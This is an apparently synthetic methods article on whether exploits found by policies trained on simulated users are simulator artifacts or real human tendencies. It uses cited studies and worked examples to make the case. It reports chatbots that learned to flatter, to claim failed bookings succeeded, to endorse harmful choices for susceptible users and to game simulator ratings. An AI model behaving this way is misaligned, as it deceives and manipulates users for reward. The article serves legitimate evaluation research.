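# Distinguishing simulator artifacts from exaggerated human tendencies

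## The question and the terms it needs

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system. Depending on its design, it writes replies, gives ratings, or shifts its preferences as a person might. The AI system being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for a rule that chooses what to do next. Developers hope that a policy that scores well with the simulated user will also do well with people. But a policy can also find a behaviour that earns a high score without helping anyone. Its developers then need to know whether they have found a flaw in the simulated user or a weakness that people share.

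Developers train two hypothetical chatbots on ratings from a simulated user, which are meant to reflect how useful the answers are. The praising chatbot learns to flatter users by calling every question brilliant and every draft nearly perfect. The tilde chatbot learns to end each reply with a line of seven tildes. Training raises each chatbot's share of top-rated replies from 30% to 90% without making either one more useful. Most people would guess that flattery sways human raters at least a little and that tildes don't. That guess is probably right, but real cases are seldom so easy to sort, and even explaining what the guess means takes some care.

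### Why developers use simulated users

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it needs a great many conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues for simulation because it means no person has to take part in every attempt. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a project that builds practice tasks for customer-service agents, training ran for 1,000 steps with a batch of 64 and eight attempts. If that means eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per step, as it usually does, the run took 512,000 conversations of up to 50 turns each. For comparison, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recruited 10,101 people across nine studies. One conversation with each of them would cover about 20 of LOGIGEN's 1,000 steps.

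Simulated people are also cheaper than human participants. *SimUSER* (2025), which imitates the users of recommender systems, reports a cost of about $13 per thousand users, or 1.3 cents each, and its calls to the language model can run in parallel.

Ethics limits experiments on manipulation more than money does. Akbulut and colleagues argue that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they measured low-level stand-ins for it. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how AI agents respond to manipulative interface designs, raises the same concern about designs that exploit people's emotional vulnerabilities. It proposes using AI agents as early test subjects, provided that researchers check the results against human data.

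Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented directly on people by having dozens of AI bots debate members of a Reddit forum, who did not know about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes complaints about the lack of consent. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the university said the results would stay unpublished.

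### Three kinds of simulated user

The oldest approach is to write down rules for how a user behaves. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) did this for simulated news readers in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Each reader is defined by three probabilities of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article; a moderately left-wing reader starts at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. Whenever the recommender shows an article from the opposing wing, the program multiplies the reader's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a factor that averages more than one. A recommender trained on these readers learned to test a left-wing reader's preferences first, then show mostly right-wing articles for a while, despite getting fewer clicks, and spend the second half of the session collecting clicks on left-wing ones. Anyone can read rules like these in the code and see what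 the policy exploited. But somebody has to know the domain well enough to write them, as Bernard and Balog (2025) point out in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*.

A second approach fits a model to records of what people did. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on past recommendations and the choices that followed, to predict how preferences would change under a recommender nobody had yet deployed. Their records came from simulated users, which let them check the predictions against known preferences, but they say the results might not carry over to real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) similarly trains language models to write the user's side of a conversation.

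A fitted model's predictions become unreliable on inputs unlike those in the records, a weakness known as covariate shift. A new policy will almost certainly produce such inputs. If no reply in the records ended in seven tildes, the data don't show how a person would rate one, and the model's prediction is an arbitrary result of how it was fitted.

Developers can also tell a language model to play a user, with a few lines about who the user is and what they want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users of this kind. This approach takes little work and requires no records. But most such models were built to be helpful assistants, and the users they play are suspiciously easy to deal with. In their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues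 (2026) cite a case where researchers replaced a role-playing GPT-4o with a model trained on 384,000 real conversations, and the success rate of the agents under test dropped sharply. Still, when Bernard and Balog compared simulators on nine recommender systems, they found the one based on a language model more reliable than the rule-based one, though it too had trouble reproducing real users' ranking of the systems.

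The kinds also mix. *MIMESIS* (2026), for instance, starts from human dialogues and then trains its simulator further by reinforcement learning.

### How training finds an exploit

Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces replies, the simulated user scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm receives the score but not the reason for it, so a meaningless habit can spread in the same way as flattery. If the chatbot happens to end a reply with seven tildes and the simulated user, through some quirk, gives it a five, tildes become slightly more common. They then have more chances to earn fives, and after enough rounds every reply has them.

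*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. On that definition, the tilde chatbot has an incentive to print tildes and the praising chatbot has an incentive to praise, whether or not either has anything like a plan.

An exploit is a behaviour that earns a high score from the simulated user without providing what the score is meant to measure. If the developers had wanted to measure how pleasant the chatbot is to talk to, some of the praise would not be an exploit.

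Both chatbots have real counterparts. The counterpart for the tildes appears in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), where the system under training was itself a user simulator and a small model scored how natural its messages sounded. Within 75 steps, the simulator reached the maximum score by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. LOGIGEN's developers had a similar problem, which they call user-simulator hacking. An agent trained on a very predictable simulated customer kept its high scores with that customer, while its scores with a different one rose and then fell. They suspect that the agent had learned phrasings that got the first customer to give extra hints.

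In the case of praise, Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that the authoritative tone of many language models may have the same kind of origin, since a confident wrong answer can win a human rater's approval. This is a conjecture about people, unlike the 75-step result, which was measured on a machine.

### What the verdict can be

Suppose the developers now show the same replies to human raters, who also give top ratings to 30% of the plain ones. An exploit *transfers* if it also works on people.

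The human figure stays at 30% when the tildes are added. The simulated user's response was a simulator artifact, meaning a response that no person would give for any comparable reason. The reason matters even when people and the simulator respond alike. Human ratings might have gone up a little because some raters took the tildes for an official seal, while the simulated user was reacting to a coincidence in its training data, where tildes often closed the best answers. The exploit would then transfer to people, but the simulator's response would still be an artifact, and the developers would have been right about people only by luck.

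Suppose the praise raises the human figure from 30% to 42%. People then respond in the same direction as the simulated user but a fifth as strongly (12 points against 60), so the simulated user's response is an amplified human tendency. If the human figure had risen to 88% instead, the simulated user's tendency would be about human size. In this case, the simulated user would have reflected human behavior accurately, and the mistake would be using ratings to measure usefulness.

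A simulated user's response can also mix artifact and exaggeration, and this is probably common. For example, the praising chatbot might open every reply with "excellent question", a phrase that the simulated user's instructions happen to list as a mark of a good assistant. If removing that phrase but keeping the rest of the flattery shrinks the gain from 60 points to 20, then 40 points were an artifact, and the remaining 20 are an exaggeration of the 12 that people show. The labels therefore apply to parts of a response, and the same exploit can produce both.

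Calling a simulated user "unrealistic" can mean that it responds in a way people don't, or that it responds as people do but by the wrong amount. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped their simulated readers' click probabilities at 0.75 because they thought a reader who clicks on everything from their own side was unrealistic. The cap limits how much readers click, but it doesn't address whether opposing articles polarise people. They relied on field research for that.

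*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) shows the two faults. Huang took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on a GPT model pushed back after 27.1% of each. On a smaller set of about 200 conversations, a simulator built on Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, compared with 21.2% and 9.4% for real users.

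Both simulators are unrealistic. But halve the Claude figures and they come to 21.7% and 11.8%, which is close to the human ones, while no scaling factor will turn 27.1 and 27.1 into 20.5 and 8.2. (The Claude comparison was exploratory, and a language model rather than a person decided what counted as pushback, so the neat halving may be partly luck.)

### Two tests and two mistakes

A frequency-based test measures how often people respond as the simulated user did. For the praising chatbot, this means showing people flattering and plain replies and counting top ratings. The test needs no theory of why anyone responds as they do, and its result is hard to dispute when the human effect is zero. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however. When Huang gave the GPT-based simulator examples of real users' messages to imitate, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to the human rate,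 which would look like an improvement if nothing else were measured. But the simulator still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements.

A mechanism-based test compares the conditions on which a response depends in people and in simulated users. For example, it checks whether the effect of praise on ratings fades for both when the praise is obviously automatic. In Huang's data, the GPT-based simulator pushed back after 21% of the challenges that a judge model rated correct and 49% of those it rated incorrect; for real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. The simulator's pushback depended mostly on whether the challenge was factually correct, while people were mostly defending a position. This kind of test can't measure the size of the effect, since a simulated user could respond to praise under exactly the same conditions as people do, but five times too strongly.

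The tests guard against two mistakes, one of which is dismissing a real danger. Top ratings for 90% of flattering replies look absurd, so a developer might attribute the whole result to the simulator and release a chatbot that still has the 12-point effect on people. That effect may also vary between users. Williams and colleagues defend their simulated feedback as plausible for certain minorities of users, and an average over all raters can hide a larger effect on a minority.

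The opposite mistake is to treat a software flaw as a fact about people, such as by concluding from the tilde chatbot that users are easily swayed by punctuation. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision at hand.

Some researchers do check whether a policy has merely learned the simulator's preferences. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) does this for policies that find loopholes in simulated systems of rules. The researchers gave the policy's language model 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair the simulator would score higher. The model could not reliably tell, and they count this as evidence against an artifact. It is weak evidence, because trial and error can push a chatbot towards seven tildes without making it able to say which option the simulator would score higher.

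## Finding which part of the simulator the exploit depends on

Developers can test which part of the simulated user an exploit depends on, whereas asking the policy what the simulated user will prefer tells them little. The simulated user may have up to three parts: a reply generator that writes the user's next message, a rating model that scores the AI system's output, and an update rule that changes the user's state (their mood, beliefs or preferences) from one step to the next. Developers first reproduce the exploit, then reduce it to the smallest version that still works, and then replace the parts one at a time to see which replacement makes the gain disappear.

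### Reproducing the exploit and stripping it down

A high score from one training run may be luck, so the first step is to test the finished policy on users it wasn't trained on. Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested their recommender on four new readers, including one on the far left who clicked on half the left-wing articles and one in twenty of the rest. The recommender used the same polarising strategy as before. Williams and colleagues got similar harmful behaviours from two training algorithms, though one was slower and less reliable.

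Developers also need a well-chosen baseline. Evans and Kasirzadeh built a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has drawn the most clicks per article. It scored about as well as the polarising recommender. The polarising strategy was real and reappeared each time they retrained, but it added hardly any gain over the baseline that could be traced to a part of the simulator.

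Stripping means deleting or changing parts of the exploit to find out which ones it needs. The developers of the tilde chatbot would cut the line from seven tildes to three, then to one, then swap it for hyphens or move it to the top of the reply, keeping each change if the ratings stay high. If any line of punctuation works, the rating model may be responding to something that looks like a neat sign-off, and a person might conceivably do the same. If only seven tildes work, it is hard to think of a reason a person would rate those replies higher.

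A reply can also contain two features that are each enough to keep the score high, so deleting only one doesn't lower it. Once developers know the smallest version of the exploit that still works, they should delete only the feature left in that version from the full exploit and see whether the score falls.

### Counterfactual pairs and the RATE method

Each deletion produces a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. A line of code can remove tildes and leave everything else unchanged. Praise is harder to remove because it runs through the whole reply, so developers would normally ask a language model to rewrite the reply without it. But the model will probably also fix typos and tidy the formatting, and if the score changes, any of those edits may be the cause.

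*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting the text twice. Let $y$ be a flattering reply, $y'$ the version after a rewrite that removes the flattery, and $y''$ the version after a second rewrite that puts it back. RATE estimates how much flattery adds to the score by subtracting the score of $y'$ from the score of $y''$, rather than from the score of $y$. Both $y'$ and $y''$ have gone through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling, and its effect cancels in the subtraction. For a reply that starts out without flattery, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the estimate is the first rewrite's score minus the second's.

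Averaging the change in score over many replies gives the effect of flattery. Replies that started plain are best averaged separately from those that started flattering, because adding praise may raise the score more than removing it lowers it.

The RATE paper tests its double-rewrite method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score. It adds typos only to the reviews that do. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct estimate of zero. When more of the words had typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed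 close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method can rule out a suspected feature as well as confirm one. Comparing the average scores of long and short replies makes many reward models look strongly biased towards length. RATE's estimates were so much smaller that Reber and colleagues think the apparent bias may come mainly from how people had measured it.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature under test, and that they add to the score separately from that feature. Praise may well break the first assumption, since adding it lengthens a reply and removing it shortens one. Asking the rewriter to replace praise with neutral text of the same length would help.

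A rewriter may also remove the feature that the exploit relies on. Suppose the praising chatbot's ratings depend partly on the exact words "excellent question". After two rewrites, the reply flatters again but may open with "great point", so RATE would measure the effect of flattery in general and miss the effect of the phrase. Developers should therefore also compare $y$ with $y''$. Both flatter, so a large drop in score from $y$ to $y''$ means the rewriter removed something else that the simulated user was rewarding, which developers can identify with more deletions.

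### Replacing one component at a time

Suppose the praising chatbot's developers now replace parts of the simulator one at a time. With a new reply generator, praise raises top ratings by 58 percentage points instead of the original 60, and with a new update rule it still raises them by 60. A new rating model gives top ratings to 50% of plain replies and 65% of flattering ones, a gain of 15 points, so about 45 of the original 60 points depended on the old rating model. The developers have to score the plain replies again after every swap. If they had compared the new 65% with the original 30% for plain replies, they would have calculated a remaining gain of 35 points.

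If replacing either of two parts removes the whole gain, the exploit depends on both. For example, praise might make the reply generator write friendlier messages, and the rating model might score friendly conversations highly.

The rating model is the easiest part to test because a new one can rescore saved conversations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs of answers, one more flattering than the other, and scored them with four reward models and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded). The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it roughly half the time, about as often as people did, but they often disagreed with people about particular pairs. An exploit based on flattery could therefore raise scores a lot under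 one rating model and hardly at all under another.

Swapping the reply generator or the update rule means running the conversations again, because the new part changes what happens next. Carroll and colleagues made such a swap in a simulation where a user's taste is a direction on a circle and drifts as the recommender shows them items. They trained one recommender on users who followed the original drift rule and another on users simulated by a network they had fitted to past records. They then scored both recommenders by the original rule and by the network's estimates.

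The recommender trained on the network's users earned 6.49 units of engagement by the network's estimate and 6.40 by the original rule, so its success didn't depend on the network's errors. But the network made the side effects look milder. One measure of these is how much users would have liked the same recommendations if their tastes had drifted under random recommendations instead. It was 1.48 by the network's estimate and −1.83 by the original rule. Swapping out a component can therefore show that it didn't cause the gain but is badly wrong about something else.

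Developers can also replace a part of the simulator before training to test whether the policy still learns the exploit. Evans and Kasirzadeh use this kind of comparison to define user tampering. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would act differently from the recommender that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. This definition is too strict to apply literally, because their own recommender varied a little between training runs, so two runs in the same world would also differ somewhere. A practical version would train several recommenders in each world and compare how often they show readers articles from the opposing side. Their centrist reader served as a rough control, because the polarising rule didn't affect that reader and the recommender showed what the reader already liked.

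*LOGIGEN* reports a cleaner comparison of this kind. Its predictable and less predictable simulated customers used the same language model and differed only in temperature (0.1 against 1.0), a setting that controls how random the wording is. This ties the hacking to the customer's predictability and not just to the choice of model.

Sometimes no replacement is available for a part of the simulator, and people have to check the existing part's output. The simulator in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* turns a written plan into a list of recorded actions before applying its rules. If that step misread plans in the policy's favour, the policy could score well without finding a real loophole. Pairs of human annotators therefore checked 64 plans. The simulator had recorded actions for 46 of them. Both annotators accepted its reading in 34 of those cases, only one did in 11, and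 neither did in one. They accepted all 18 cases where it had recorded no actions. These results are reassuring on average, but an exploit could still depend on misreadings in the 12 cases that one or both annotators did not accept, and the developers would want to know whether those plans earned unusually high scores.

### Impossible and improbable responses

If the exploit's gain depends on a change that no person could undergo, the response is an artifact, and the developers don't need human data to establish this. For example, a simulated user might lose all trust in a chatbot at one turn and regain it all at the next because the program resets its state. Or it might lower its rating because of an error message that no user can see.

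A person might give an improbable response but not an impossible one, and only data can show how rare an improbable response is. Evans and Kasirzadeh cap a reader's chance of clicking at 75%. Without a cap, their update rule would eventually push that chance past 100%, which is impossible, but a cap of 100% would be enough to prevent this. The lower cap also rules out readers who are merely unlikely, such as someone who clicks on nine in ten articles from their own side. The researchers call the 75% figure arbitrary.

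Developers can write checks for many impossible responses and run them automatically:

- Stop the run if a probability leaves the range from 0 to 1 or a rating leaves its scale.
- Change something the user can't see, such as a tool's error log, and confirm that the rating stays the same.
- Confirm that the user's state at the start of each turn matches the state at the end of the last one, unless something happened in between.
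- Run several very different policies and count the outcomes. If one outcome occurs every time whatever the policy does, the code is probably fixing it.
- List what a person could do at each step, including nothing, and confirm that the simulated user can do it too.

Carroll and colleagues' simulation would fail the last check because its users have to pick something from every set of recommendations. The researchers call this requirement unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing. A recommender that gained by filling the page with things nobody wants would be exploiting the lack of that option.

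Sudden jumps in taste are harder to classify. The same simulation divides the circle of tastes into 36 directions, and its update rule gives every direction some chance of being next, so a simulated user could switch to the opposite taste in one step. Real people occasionally change that abruptly too. A check can flag every change of more than, say, 90 degrees, but someone has to choose that limit by judgment because it can't be derived from logic alone.

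In Carroll and colleagues' simulator, users whose tastes lie at 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly and so yield more engagement. The trained recommender drives users towards 270 degrees, although under random recommendations most would drift towards 80. People may well hold some tastes more firmly than others, so the pattern is possible, but the designers chose where the two points lie and how strongly they pull users. If they made users' choices equally random everywhere, steering users to one point should no longer increase engagement.

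Researchers sometimes use "artifact" for both simulator artifacts and exaggerated human tendencies. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) applies it to simulated users that agree with an AI system's errors and to those that stick to their persona with unrealistic consistency. People also agree with confident mistakes, and some are very consistent, so under the definitions used here both responses count as improbable at most until someone measures them.

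### Four environments, four sources of reward

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in four simulated settings and published their prompts, so readers can trace the reward in each. A rating model scores every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The rating model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth, action advice, where the researchers found Llama too unrealistic. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rating model gives each one. The top sixteenth of conversations by reward count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the chatbot trains on those labels.

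The labelling step has no human counterpart. People give a thumbs-up when they like a reply, but this step gives one to the top sixteenth of replies even if all of them are terrible. A slight bias in the ratings can have a strong effect on training. The researchers chose this method because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally.

In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as overspending, smoking or violence, and the chatbot replies once. The reward depends on one line in the rating model's prompt. In the overspending version, this line describes a susceptible user as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and any other user as someone who wants to hear the opposite. The chatbot learned to encourage susceptible users and treat the others properly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

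The researchers also changed the description of the user. In most runs it hinted that susceptible users were gullible, but in one variant the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster with this variant. The description evidently just helps the chatbot identify the users who will reward the behaviour, while the line in the rating prompt causes them to reward it. A person could respond as that line describes, since someone who wants permission to overspend may reward a therapist who gives it. But the researchers think it unrealistic that every user would, and they expect many to prefer a difficult truth.

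In booking assistance, the exploit depends on a limit that real users are more likely to share, which is that they can't see the errors a tool returns to the chatbot. The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, the chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error. The rating prompt includes the line "The user doesn't like errors." The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

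Real customers could respond the same way, because they can't lower a rating over a lie they can't detect. A replacement test is to show the rating model the error message. If lying then no longer raises the rating, the exploit depends on the user's ignorance, which real customers share.

Two other features of the set-up are less lifelike. The tool fails every time, which the researchers admit is unrealistic, but this affects how often the chatbot has something to hide, not how a user reacts. The conversation also ends before the user would arrive at the theatre without a ticket. A second rating after the user finds out would show how much of the reward depends on that early ending, though the early ending is realistic for a company that collects ratings straight after each chat.

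In action advice, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication. The reward involves more steps here. After the chatbot gives advice, a separate model estimates on a five-point scale how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program samples a decision from that estimate. Another prompt then gives the simulated user their decision and how they felt about it. Users who take the harmful action have a good experience, and the rating prompt describes the user as emotional and rating replies by how they feel. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would go ahead.

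People can be swayed by advice, and a happy person may rate a chatbot generously. The simulation is less realistic about what happens in between. A first cigarette may be pleasant, but the designers made the harmful choice turn out well every time. The researchers call the set-up unrealistic for this reason. They defend it by saying they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it would, and they add that a chatbot might learn to pick out the users most likely to enjoy the harmful choice. That is a fair defence of their claim, but it gives a developer no reason to expect an effect of the same size in people. Drawing the user's feelings from a realistic mix of good and bad experiences would show how much of the gain remains.

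The decision step needs checking too. The published formula passes the model's average answer through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and any positive number to a value above one half. Unless the code shifts the scale first, the simulated user would take the harmful action at least half the time, whatever the chatbot said. Running a chatbot that always advises against the action, and counting how often users still take it, would show whether this happens.

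When users revealed a political leaning while asking about a contested topic, the chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. The rating prompt names the user's ideology and adds that the user will prefer responses that align with it. Many people do like to hear their own views repeated, but the prompt leaves out users who enjoy disagreement. The replacement test is easy to run here. Developers can delete the sentence about preferring aligned responses, keep the user's ideology, and rescore the same conversations. If agreement still earns higher ratings, the language model's default simulation of a partisan user is enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, the reward came from the sentence the designers added.

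## Checking how often people respond that way

Once developers have traced the reward to a sentence in a prompt or a quirk of the rating model, they know why the simulated user responds as it does. They can then use a frequency-based test to count how many people would do the same. To test the booking assistant that lies about failed bookings, they would show one group of people a false confirmation and another group an honest error message, and ask both groups to rate the chat immediately.

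### Two frequencies

"How often do people do this?" can mean how often people meet the input, or how often they respond once they have met it. Any rate taken from records of past behaviour multiplies the two:

$$P(\text{input and response}) = P(\text{input}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{input})$$

Suppose the praising chatbot's developers search a million rated replies from an older chatbot and find 500 that are as flattering as the new chatbot's. Users gave top ratings to 210 of these (42%), but would have given them to only 150 of 500 plain replies (30%). Flattery therefore added only 60 top ratings per million of the older chatbot's replies. The new chatbot flatters in every reply, so if users respond at the same rate, flattery will add 120,000 top ratings per million.

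The users are the same in the second case, but training has raised the share of flattering replies from 0.05% to 100%. How often people see an input is therefore not evidence of how they respond to it. For example, users see "please" and "thank you" all the time, but that doesn't show that the words sway their ratings.

Old records can still give a rough response rate if they contain enough examples. But nobody assigned the flattery at random. If the older chatbot mostly flattered users who were already pleased, those users would have given more top ratings anyway. Developers can avoid this problem by running an experiment that assigns replies at random, and they have to run one if the records contain no examples of the exploit.

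### What a small sample can settle

The test needs few people when the simulator is badly wrong. Suppose 100 people rate replies that end in seven tildes, 100 others rate the same replies without them, and both groups give top ratings to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the tildes is then about −13 to +13 percentage points, which is wide but easily excludes the 60-point effect that the simulated user showed. The developers can stop trusting the simulator on tildes right away, without having to explain why the simulator favors them, which is useful because theories of bias are easy to make up.

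Detecting smaller effects requires more people. If praise raises top ratings from 30% to 42%, a study needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 100 per group, the developers could easily miss it and wrongly classify the effect of praise as a simulator artifact, like the effect of tildes.

### How close simulated users come to people on average

Developers might hope to replace the separate tests for each exploit with a single test of whether their simulator behaves like people in general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Three separate groups of people each covered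 every task, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble one another.

The User-Sim Index combines the results as a plain average of six parts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulator with the highest index, built on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
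| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt, certainty, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the same conversations | 97.4 | 74.3 |

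The four parts about behaviour use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a feature appears at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, its score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its turns would get the same score. The formula measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction, so developers can't tell from a low score whether their simulator exaggerates a human tendency or understates it.

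To compare task outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty. They calculate the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. To compare ratings, they average the distance between the simulator's survey answers and people's.

In the comparison, simulators made several large errors. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulators made its job easier by volunteering information and staying polite. The stronger models released since then won't necessarily score higher on the index, because general ability was a poor predictor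 of scores outside the GPT family.

The researchers also tried to fix one simulator, GPT-5-mini, by prompting it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

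### Why a good average cannot clear an exploit

Even a simulator that reached 92.7 could have the tilde flaw, because the index covers only what happened in those conversations. Suppose the simulator's ratings match people's exactly except on replies that end in seven tildes, which it overrates by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one reply in a thousand ends that way, the average rating error is 0.0006. The ratings part of the index falls by 0.06 points and the whole index by 0.01, far less than the differences between one group of people and another. But if a policy trains on the simulator until every reply ends in seven tildes, the average error becomes 0.6. The index misses this because it is based on ordinary conversations, which are a poor sample of what a trained policy will produce.

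An average over all turns can also hide differences in how often simulators and people react to mistakes. Before the new prompt, GPT-5-mini used emotional wording in 1.3% of its turns, the same as people. But Zhou and colleagues note that they counted such wording across all turns, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent. A simulator that expressed annoyance at random could therefore have the same rate as a customer who expressed it in response to mistakes. Developers who want to know how users react to a lie or an error need to count only the replies that follow one.

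Errors can cancel as well. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review how researchers check language models that stand in for the participants of experiments. They show that a model with small errors, or with errors that average zero, can still give a badly wrong estimate of an effect if its errors depend on the feature under study. For the praising chatbot, let $\varepsilon$ be the simulated user's rating minus the rating people would give. The simulator then misstates the effect of praise by

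$$E[\varepsilon \mid \text{praise}] - E[\varepsilon \mid \text{no praise}]$$

Suppose a model rates flattering replies 10 points too high and plain ones 10 points too low. With equal numbers of each, its average error is zero, but it overstates the effect of flattery by 20 points. The review cites a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

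Simulated participants also show effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues discuss a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, and the two figures may come from different models. If they come from the same model, finding an effect in the simulation would barely change the odds of finding it in people.

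### Calibrating against human data

In their review, Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a simulator alongside human data. In what they call the heuristic approach, researchers show that the simulator resembles people on some tasks and then trust it on related ones. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulator is unbiased on the new task. Statistical calibration instead uses a human sample to correct the simulated estimate directly.

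One such method is prediction-powered inference. People rate a small set of replies, the simulated user rates the same replies, and it also rates a much larger set that no person has seen. The estimate of the human average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y - \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{shared}} - \bar f_{\text{extra}}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human rating, $\bar f_{\text{shared}}$ is the simulator's average on the replies that people also rated, and $\bar f_{\text{extra}}$ is its average on the larger set. The weight $\lambda$, which makes the estimate as precise as possible, shrinks towards zero if the simulator's ratings carry no information about people's.

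Suppose people give top ratings to 42% of 200 flattering replies, while the simulated user gives top ratings to 88% of the same 200 and 90% of another 10,000. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimate is 42 − 0.5 × (88 − 90), or 43%. The simulator's error of 46 points cancels because it is in both of the simulator's averages. The simulator affects the estimate only through the difference between those averages, which suggests that the 200 replies were slightly less appealing than the rest.

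The method assumes that the small set and the large one come from the same population of replies. Developers break that assumption if they calibrate on ordinary replies and then apply the correction to an exploit, so the human sample has to include the exploit. For example, if people and the simulated user both give top ratings to 30% of ordinary replies, the simulator appears to need no correction. If the simulated user then gives top ratings to 90% of flattering replies, the formula with $\lambda$ at 1 becomes 30 − (30 − 90), and the "calibrated" estimate is 90%.

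Even when researchers use calibration properly, it has so far only slightly reduced the amount of human data they need. In one case from the review, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combination was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether someone with enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias might be just as happy using the human data alone. For a single exploit, the answer will usually be yes. The large simulated sample might be worth adding if the developers have hundreds of exploits to check and the simulator predicts people fairly well on most of them.

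Developers who use human conversations to improve the simulator should set some aside for testing, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. If a simulator is tuned to match one set of people, testing it against the same people will make it look more lifelike than it is.

### How many people it takes to meet one responder

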